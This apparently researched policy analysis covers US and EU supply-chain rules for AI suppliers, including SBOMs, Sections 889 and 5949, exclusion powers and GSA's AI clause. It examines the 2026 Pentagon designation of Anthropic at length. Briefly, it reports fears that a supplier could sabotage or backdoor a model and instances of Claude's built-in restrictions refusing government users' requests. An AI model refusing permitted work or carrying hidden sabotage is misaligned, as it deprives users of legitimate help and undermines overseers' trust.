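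*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted the labels that developers attach to models on the site. Of 1,922,385 models, 7.1% had a label naming a training dataset and 29.6% had one naming a base model. The dataset share is much lower than in Erfan and colleagues' sample, probably because this count included models that hardly anyone uses. The base model share is harder to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no base model.

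The example vendor would probably choose a popular model from a large developer, with better documentation than most. But naming a dataset is a low standard. If a developer names only the small set of examples it used for fine-tuning and says nothing about pretraining, the dataset field in the generated SBOM would still count as complete.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted on 23 October 2024, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. Prado and colleagues give December 2027 as the date for full compliance and enforcement. The requirement applies to products on the EU market whether or not the customer is a government, while an American supplier needs to provide an SBOM only if a customer asks for one.

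The European Commission contributed to CISA's 2026 list, but CISA warns that not all of the list's elements reflect EU law, so a company that follows the American list can't assume it has met the European requirement. Prado and colleagues add that a company's choice of tool could put it in breach without its knowledge, because two tools can produce different lists for the same product.

If the example vendor sold a version of its assistant that European customers install themselves, it would need an SBOM for that version. It could then give one to a US agency with little extra work, although it would have to regenerate the list from the hosted service, whose components may differ. The Act could therefore bring US agencies more SBOMs than M-26-05 does. Agencies wouldn't necessarily learn more about models, since an SBOM that satisfies a general software rule may still omit training data.

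## What does Section 889 forbid, and where does it touch an AI company?

An agency could accept an SBOM from the example vendor that leaves the server hardware blank, but it can't overlook equipment from certain Chinese companies, because Congress banned that equipment in Section 889. The ban also covers things no SBOM would list, such as the cameras in the vendor's offices, so an AI company can violate it even if its product contains nothing Chinese.

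### The named companies

Section 889 names five companies and also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. Huawei and ZTE make telecommunications equipment such as routers, Hytera makes two-way radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras. The ban also covers services that these companies provide or that run on their equipment. The Secretary of Defense can add other producers of telecommunications or video surveillance technology if he reasonably believes that the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to them.

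Section 889 covers equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only when it is used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or "other national security purposes". The last category is open-ended and a contracting officer may read it broadly, so a company would be taking a risk if it argued that a Hikvision camera monitoring its own car park serves none of these purposes.

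### How far Part A and Part B extend

Part A covers what the government buys, while Part B covers the company it buys from. The interim rule that put Part B into contracts, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), applies it to a company's use of covered equipment "regardless of whether that usage is in performance of work under a Federal contract". A company with just one federal customer therefore has to remove covered equipment from its whole business, including a warehouse that serves only private customers. The ban applies even to micro-purchases, the smallest federal purchases.

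The rule responds to concerns that trouble in a contractor's systems could disrupt the agencies that rely on the contractor, and that covered equipment could let someone extract sensitive data from those systems. Both dangers exist wherever the equipment sits in a company's network, which is a fair argument for such a wide ban.

Part B covers only the company that signs the contract. It forbids an agency to contract with an "entity" that uses the equipment, and an agency has no contract with a subcontractor. Part A, by contrast, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Part B doesn't cover a contractor's parent or sister companies either. In 2020 the FAR Council considered extending it to those based in the United States, but the clause it proposed in June 2026 still covers only the contractor. A corporate group could keep its Huawei routers in one subsidiary and sign federal contracts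 through another, as long as the second didn't rely on the first one's network.

Recipients of federal grants face a similar ban, even without a federal contract. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022), Section 889 restrictions have applied to them since August 2020. These recipients would include a university laboratory that trains models with grant money.

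### "Substantial or essential component"

Both parts apply only if a system uses the covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as "critical technology". A component is substantial or essential if the equipment, system or service cannot work properly without it. The router that connects agency staff to the example vendor's assistant clearly qualifies.

This limit is weaker than it looks, because the statute refers to a component "of any system". Suppose the vendor's Huawei modem only sends fuel readings from a backup generator to a maintenance firm. The assistant would work without the modem, but the fuel-monitoring system wouldn't, so the result under Part B depends on which system is considered. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would help a little by stating that a component used only for an ancillary function is not substantial or essential. But it would also define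 a system as a group of interacting parts that form "a unified whole", which could describe either the generator's monitor or the entire data centre.

### Exceptions and waivers

Section 889 has two exceptions. The first allows services that connect to someone else's facilities, such as roaming, so an employee traveling abroad for work may use a phone on a network built by Huawei. The second covers equipment that can't route users' data or let anyone inspect it. A simple signal amplifier might qualify, but a router ordinarily wouldn't.

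Agency heads could waive Part B for a particular contractor, but these waivers had to expire by 13 August 2022. The contractor had to justify its need for more time, list the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The agency had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and notify Congress. The FAR Council expected this process to take at least a few weeks and told agencies they could reasonably choose a bidder that needed no waiver. The 2026 proposal still refers to government waivers, but it would let contracting officers pass over a bidder that needs one.

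The Pentagon has a stricter ban for nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. *Class Deviation* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), extends this ban to telecommunications companies connected to the Russian government. The Secretary can waive it case by case for one year, after certifying to Congress that the department is removing the equipment.

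### Representations and reports

Under the codified rules, a company first fills in an annual representation, FAR provision 52.204-26, in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's register of contractors. It ticks "does" or "does not" once for providing covered equipment to the government and once for using it. The reasonable-inquiry standard applies only to the answer about use, so a company that wrongly says it doesn't provide covered equipment can't rely on that standard in its defence.

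If either answer is "does", the company must make a further representation with each offer. It must then disclose details including the manufacturer, brand, model number and proposed use (Federal Register, 2026). If covered equipment turns up during a contract, the company has one business day to report it. It then has ten business days to describe how it tried to keep such equipment out and what more it will do.

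Officials estimate that 987,978 companies and other organisations respond each year and spend 1.84 million hours doing so, an average of a little under two hours each. That might be enough for a small consultancy to check its office, but would be far too little for a large AI company to trace the networking equipment behind all the services it rents.

### The June 2026 proposal

On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council proposed to move Section 889 into the existing Part 40 of the FAR, along with exclusion orders and other bans. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would also change how Section 889 works.

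| Point | FAR as codified | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "Critical technology" | Advanced technologies identified through export-control and related laws | Any technology without which a system can't adequately operate |
| Representation | Company ticks boxes in SAM, and sometimes in each offer | Company represents compliance by submitting an offer, unless it discloses a problem |
| Reasonable inquiry | Applies to the representation on use | One standard for all the bans: look at accessible information in the company's possession, with no audit required |
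| Activities that don't count as use | None listed | Commercial sales, maintenance, testing services, warranty services, employees' use of personal equipment |
| Reporting a discovery | One business day, then a fuller report | 72 hours, with an update if new information emerges |
| Part B in subcontracts | Not passed down | Not passed down |

The new definition of "critical technology" may change few outcomes in practice. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* calls it "significantly different" because the current definition refers to export-control laws on a limited set of technologies, such as AI and quantum computing. But a router that a network can't run without is already an essential component, so the new test would nearly coincide with the essential-component test. The main effect may be to lift the ban on covered equipment that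 appears on an export-control list but that the system could do without.

The proposed definition of telecommunications equipment, a term the current rules leave undefined, matters more to AI companies. It would include equipment that produces, transmits, receives or stores writing, images or sounds by any electronic means. Huawei also makes AI servers, and a company could argue today that a machine for training models isn't telecommunications equipment. That would be hard to argue under the new definition, because nearly every server stores or transmits writing. A chatbot that Huawei hosts might also count as a telecommunications service.

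The Council would also clarify that a company "produced" equipment if it manufactured, designed or developed it, or licensed the intellectual property. Read literally, this definition could cover a device that another firm builds under a Huawei patent licence. The Council presented its changes to Section 889 as reducing the burden on companies, so it may not have intended to cover such devices.

The rewritten exception for equipment that can't route or see data has the opposite problem, because it would cover equipment that either can't route users' traffic or can't give access to its content in a comprehensible form. A Huawei router that carried only encrypted traffic would seem to meet the second condition, although it could still redirect or cut off that traffic. A contractor would be unwise to rely on this reading, because it would undo much of the ban.

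The Council's list of activities that don't count as use is more clearly helpful. Selling Huawei phones to private customers, or repairing them, would not count as "using" them. The example vendor also would not be using covered equipment merely because an employee had a ZTE phone. The Council says these activities are not "individually" use, which leaves open whether several of them together might be.

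The uniform inquiry standard doesn't require companies to gather information they don't already have. This is reasonable for a small firm that couldn't make a cloud provider answer its questions. But it gives companies a reason not to ask, since any answer would become information they possess. The duty to report partly offsets this, because it applies whenever anyone, including a subcontractor, tells the company about banned equipment.

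The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) estimates that the paperwork would take 213,987 hours a year across 19,894 respondents. That is almost 90% less than the current estimate for Section 889 alone, even though the new total also covers exclusion orders and rules on sensitive information. Much of the reduction probably comes from replacing the tick boxes with a representation that a company makes by submitting an offer. A company would still have to check its equipment before bidding, but it would not have to record an answer, so a busy sales team could more easily make the representation without noticing.

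The FAR Council doesn't appear to have made the proposal final. It took comments on the rule until 23 July 2026 and on the paperwork estimates until 24 August. Meanwhile, agencies are applying an earlier model text through class deviations. The Federal Communications Commission adopted that text on 6 August (Diemert, 2026, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40*). It puts the representations in provision 52.240-90 and the bans in clause 52.240-91, while the June proposal puts them in 52.240-2 and 52.240-3. Diemert warns that vendors may still have to complete the old representations in SAM, and says that contracting officers will rely on the ones in the offer. The example vendor could therefore encounter three sets of clause numbers for the same statute.

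### Checking the example vendor

The cameras in the vendor's offices matter only under Part B, because the assistant doesn't depend on them. If Hikvision or Dahua made them, the vendor should replace them before it bids. A camera's label may not show who made it, since other firms have sold both companies' cameras under their own brands. A reasonable inquiry should include any invoice or manual that names the manufacturer, because that is information in the vendor's possession. If the cameras belong to the owner of the office building, it's less clear whether the vendor "uses" them.

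A router can fall under both parts of the ban. If the vendor owns a Huawei router that carries agency staff's requests to the assistant, Part A bars the agency from buying the service, and Part B bars it from contracting with the vendor. If the router serves only a separate product for private customers, Part A doesn't apply but Part B still does. The vendor should be able to check its own routers by looking at them or at purchase records.

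Rented computing is harder to check because the provider might not disclose who made its networking equipment. Part B also covers the use of a service that uses covered equipment, so if the provider's network runs on ZTE switches, the ban applies to the vendor even if it has never bought anything from ZTE. Part A applies too if the assistant runs on that network. The vendor must review any contracts or security documents it already has, but it needn't ask for more. If these show no covered equipment, it can truthfully represent that a reasonable inquiry found none, even if some is there.

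Section 889 applies differently to the machines used to train the assistant than to the machines that host it. Suppose the vendor fine-tuned its adapter in a leased data centre with Huawei routers and then ended the lease. The finished adapter doesn't use those routers, so Part A doesn't apply, and Part B covers what the vendor uses now. The agency could buy the assistant without either party breaking the ban. The same is true of the base model, whatever equipment its developer used for pretraining.

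The computing provider may also have a landlord, who might guard the building with Dahua cameras. Those cameras could affect the vendor if they are an essential part of the hosting service it rents, but cameras elsewhere in the landlord's business don't. One could argue that they are essential because a data centre needs physical security to function properly, or that they aren't because the computers would run just as well without them. The proposal's sentence on ancillary functions would strengthen the second argument. The vendor would need to know who made the cameras and what its lease promises about security.

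The labelling contractor abroad may well have Huawei routers in its office, since Huawei sells widely outside the United States. Part B doesn't flow down to the contractor, so the contractor can keep them without breaching any clause. But the vendor uses the contractor's labelling service, and a service delivered through a Huawei router arguably "uses" covered equipment. As with its computing provider, the vendor has to act on what it already knows, for example from a questionnaire in which the contractor listed its network equipment.

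The June proposal may restrict such contractors further. The part of the clause that implements Part A would forbid a company to provide covered equipment to the government or to use it in performing the contract, and this part does flow down to subcontractors. If the vendor hired the contractor to label new examples for the agency, a Huawei router in the contractor's office could breach the clause. Examples that the contractor finished before the vendor won the contract wouldn't be affected. The broader ban may be an unintended result of combining several bans in one sentence, since the Council doesn't list it among its changes.

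### What Section 889 leaves out

Section 889 doesn't cover model weights, because a downloaded file is neither equipment nor a service. Even weights that Huawei published would probably fall outside the ban, though a version that Huawei hosted might be covered. Section 889 also doesn't cover training data, whoever collected or labelled it, and it doesn't restrict who may work for a contractor or where.

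An AI company could fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model on data from a Chinese supplier, with engineers based in China, and still comply with Section 889, as long as neither the company nor the services it relied on used covered equipment. Other measures, including exclusion orders and the foreign-origin terms in GSA's clause, may stop the company from selling the model to the government.

The ban also has little effect on most chips. A processor is not telecommunications equipment merely because a Chinese factory made it, and Section 889 doesn't name China's main chipmakers, which Congress dealt with separately four years later.

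### Section 5949 and Chinese semiconductors

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 bars agencies from buying certain electronic products and services that contain chips from three Chinese companies. They are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). After consulting intelligence or law enforcement leaders, the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add companies connected to a foreign government of concern. DLA Piper notes that an addition takes effect only once it appears in the Federal Register.

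CXMT and YMTC are the more likely problem for an AI company. Their memory and storage chips can go into any server, including one with American-designed AI processors. The company that assembles a server may also switch memory suppliers without changing the model number.

The FAR Council asked for early comments in May 2024 and received 18 responses. It published a proposed rule on 17 February 2026. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026) describes this as the second-to-last step in the rulemaking. Comments closed on 20 April, and the Council doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

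Under the proposal, a company would make a reasonable inquiry into its supply chain, then certify that its product contains no banned chips or disclose any it finds. JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* adds that companies might have to report later discoveries within 72 hours. A safe harbour would protect companies that make accurate disclosures in time, which would give them a better reason to look for problems than Section 889 does.

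Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) identifies two limits on the proposal. It would exempt most commercial services, because the government may be a small customer and the chips may pose little risk to it. It would also exempt banned chips in equipment that existed before the start date. The example vendor probably couldn't use the first exemption, which doesn't cover commercial IT services. The second would help for a while, but AI companies buy new servers often and would have to check each new batch. Section 5949 also has a second part, which applies deeper in the supply chain but covers only critical systems, and an ordinary office assistant probably doesn't qualify as one.

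Section 5949 therefore applies more directly than Section 889 to the hardware that runs AI. It still wouldn't cover a model's history. An agency could buy a product built on a base model that another company had trained on servers containing SMIC chips, because the model's weights contain no semiconductors.

### Hardware bills of materials

A vendor can't certify that a server is free of YMTC chips unless someone has recorded which chips are in it. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the physical parts in a product, as an SBOM lists its software. In September 2023 CISA published a voluntary HBOM framework prepared by a task force of officials and companies. It gives suppliers a common format and a set of possible data fields. Buyers choose the fields that suit their purpose, such as checking compliance with a ban or finding parts that are insecure or might become scarce. Vought referred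 agencies to this framework in M-26-05.

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) would also help with Section 889, especially when a camera made by one company is sold under another's brand. Under the June 2026 proposal, a contractor that discovers a banned product would have to name, as far as it knows, the facilities that designed, fabricated, assembled, packaged and tested it. Few companies could gather this information within 72 hours unless the manufacturer had already recorded it.

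For the machines it rents, the example vendor would need HBOMs from its computing provider, who would need them from the server manufacturers. Those companies may consider their supplier lists trade secrets, and the framework doesn't require them to share the lists. A hardware list is also harder to check than a software one. Anyone with a copy of a program can scan it for unlisted packages, but checking a server's chips requires opening the machine and trusting the markings on the chips, and the vendor can't open a computer in someone else's building.

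## How does the government decide which AI suppliers and models to exclude?

Section 889 wouldn't stop an agency from buying an assistant built on Huawei's published weights. Officials who want to keep out a particular AI company or model have to use other powers. Three statutory powers let them exclude a supplier, Congress can ban a developer's models by name, and a buying agency can write limits on foreign AI into its contracts. In 2026 the Department of War used two of the statutory powers against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. One federal court set its decision aside and another upheld it.

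### The three exclusion powers

Two of the powers come from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Under the first, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, recommends that the government exclude a supplier or product. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue an exclusion order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The second power, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets the head of one agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without going through the Council.

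The third power, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is older and narrower. Congress created it in 2010 out of fear that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces.

| Point | Exclusion order under FASCSA | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One of three senior officials, on the Council's recommendation | The head of the agency | The Secretary of Defense, for the military |
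| Finding | The supplier or product poses a supply chain risk | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same, in writing |
| Notice to the supplier | Notice and 30 days to respond | The same, but the agency can act first if the need is urgent | None before the decision, though the Secretary must notify Congress |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit | Ordinary federal trial court |

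A supplier notified of an exclusion under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

The statutes also define "supply chain risk" differently. Both definitions mention sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, but Section 3252 refers to the risk that "an adversary" may "otherwise subvert" a system, while FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic won one case and lost the other partly because of these differences in wording.

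Exclusion orders have been rare. The first to appear in SAM, in September 2025, named Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The Director of National Intelligence issued it, so it covers only the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. It is unclear how many orders have followed. The FAR rule of October 2023 requires contractors to search SAM for new orders at least every three months.

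These orders can apply to a model in a way that Section 889 can't, because they may cover software and other information technology. If an order named the developer of the example vendor's base model, the vendor would have to replace the model, even though it had downloaded the weights for free and ran them on its own servers. It would also have to train a new adapter, since an adapter works only with the weights it was made for.

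### The dispute over military uses of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce the policy only by contract, because it couldn't see how the military was using the model.

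In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

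Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto over the military. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The two designations

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both sections 3252 and 4713. The department's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

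Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press during negotiations.

Michael's other complaint was that someone at Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and to questions Anthropic had asked the contractor Palantir. Michael said the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before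 the designations that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco over section 3252 and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit over section 4713. At first the courts disagreed on whether to suspend the designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

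### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and that the department had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

Her account of the technology undercut much of Michael's memo. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department or its contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model. It has to train a new model to change how Claude behaves, and the department and outside cloud providers test each new one before anyone uses it in operations. The department had backed away from its claim about backdoors by the time of the ruling. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

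The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic. The department's lawyers argued in July that it cannot evaluate AI models because they are "staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Fortune, 2026). This is a better argument than the one about backdoors, because nobody can determine how a model will behave by inspecting its weights. But it applies equally to the companies that would replace Anthropic, so the department needed another reason to single Anthropic out.

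Lin also concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company used the negotiations for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department said it would have made the same decision even if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin wasn't persuaded, partly because the department had also told her that it would worry about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here." The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

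Lin also found nothing in the record to show that the department had considered less intrusive measures, as section 3252 requires. She found that Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went beyond the statute, which covers only national security systems, and that the department had denied Anthropic the hearing that the Constitution required beforehand. She ruled for the government on a few points, rejecting a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, among others, and said the department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

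Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, accepted that courts should review national security decisions. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander may well need to know in advance what a system will refuse to do, but the department could have met that need by cancelling the contract, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

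### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas relied instead on dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Katsas wrote that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so on his reading a supplier can pose a supply chain risk without any bad motive.

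He then had to explain how Anthropic could manipulate a model it can't access. He accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but said that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin's order describes one such episode in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

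The majority's point about new versions is strong. A buyer of AI depends on what its supplier will do next, and testing today's weights can't show what that will be. But the department had some protection, since it could test each new version and decline to install it.

On less intrusive measures, the majority allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor. It also rejected Anthropic's complaint that the department had claimed urgency to skip advance notice. Katsas held that any error was harmless because the department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision.

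Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's answer on free speech. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a large contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas acknowledged that Hegseth harshly criticized the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" but read the announcement as mainly a complaint about that refusal.

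### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the free speech question. At the May hearing, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception, like the others in its list, which includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and risking a designation.

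Each side has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA, although it had used "an adversary" in section 3252 eight years earlier, and the list also includes extracting data, which a company might do without malice. But the majority's definition is so broad that an ordinary software licence could count as "denying" a function by limiting how many people may use a program or what they may do with it. The only real check would be the Secretary's own finding that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and the court deferred heavily to him on that finding.

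CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, complained that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argued that Congress's words refer to different threats from those the majority identified using a dictionary.

### How the rulings fit together

The disagreement over what counts as a supply chain risk comes mostly from differences between the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

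The two courts conflict on free speech, because they looked at the same officials' decisions in the same week. They applied somewhat different tests. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while Katsas required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin also gave most weight to what the officials had written, and Katsas to when they acted. Michael's memo makes it hard to say that Anthropic's public statements played no part, but the department had long tolerated those statements, which suggests that they might not have led to the exclusion without the refusal.

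On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility. The Pentagon declined to comment. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

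For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those that contractors run for it. In *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* (Law360), lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That would go further than the designation requires, but a company may find it cheaper than proving that its military work never uses Claude.

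If the example vendor sold its assistant to the military and the department excluded the developer of its base model, the vendor would lose the sale until it found another model. The department could also exclude the vendor itself for restrictions the vendor had trained into its adapter. In either case, the department would not have to show that anything was wrong with the weights.

### Bans on named foreign models

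Congress can also name a developer in a statute, as it did with Huawei. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep its systems free of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it. It also restricts contractors' use of such AI in performing defence contracts. The section doesn't apply to purchases by civilian agencies, so it wouldn't affect the example vendor's current sale if the customer is one.

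This ban depends on who developed a model, so it covers weights that a company downloads and runs in the United States. It would apply to a DeepSeek model that the example vendor fine-tuned to sell to the Pentagon, even if the vendor renamed the model and hosted it on American servers.

The hard cases are models derived partly from other models. An American developer might train its own model partly on text written by a DeepSeek model. The American company would have produced the new weights, but some of the model's behaviour would come from DeepSeek's model. A ban on named developers doesn't clearly cover this, and the buyer might never find out. The lineage entry in an SBOM for AI would help if the developer filled it in honestly.

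### GSA's clause, from March to October

GSA tried to deal with foreign AI more broadly through contract clause 552.239-7001. It released the first draft on 6 March 2026, three days after the Anthropic designations. The draft would have banned foreign AI outright, so JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* nicknamed it the "American AI" clause. GSA initially allowed two weeks for comments. After an outcry from industry, it extended the deadline to 3 April and put off adding the clause to its contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

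A flat ban is difficult to apply to a product with parts from many places. An American AI assistant may rely on a small open-source model from France to turn speech into text, or on a Chinese model to sort documents. The March draft also covered far more than the company that signed the contract, because GSA defined a "service provider" to include anyone who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even without a government contract.

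In June, GSA published a revised draft that narrowed the subject from AI systems in general to large language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to suppliers, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before GSA ends a contract for cause. But the June draft still placed duties on a model's whole supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that these duties would reach developers and operators who weren't parties to the main contract.

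More than 75 comments followed. According to Will, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted that principle in the final clause.

| Point | June draft | Final clause, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives passed-down duties | Companies with certain roles, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors that handle government data |
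| Vetting by the main contractor | Due diligence over everyone in those roles | Best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors |
| Open models | No separate definitions | Three categories, with different treatment |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | At any time |

The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which many agencies buy commercial products. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers add such text to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier should get something in return.

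### When the clause applies

The clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature and government data go into or come out of it. It doesn't apply if the supplier uses a model only internally, as when a construction firm uses a chatbot to draft its own emails, or if the government doesn't need or use the product's language features.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. A civilian agency might therefore avoid part of the dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic, at least where a usage restriction contradicts the clause. A supplier that considers a restriction essential would have to negotiate it before signing.

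The government may also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities it chooses. An agency can suspend use of a model at any time without making the national security finding that section 4713 requires. Suspension is much milder than a designation because the supplier would keep its other customers.

### Foreign control and open models

The final clause replaces a single ban on foreign AI with terms on a component's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. The same model can be treated differently under each term. For example, engineers in China might train a model for a company in Singapore, and an American firm might then host it in Virginia. A rule about origin would depend on where the model was trained, while a rule about jurisdiction would depend on which government can give orders to the companies involved.

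A main contractor doesn't have to pass these terms down for open-source components or fully open models, but it does for an open-weight model like the example vendor's. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes, among other things, its architecture and the data used for validation and testing.

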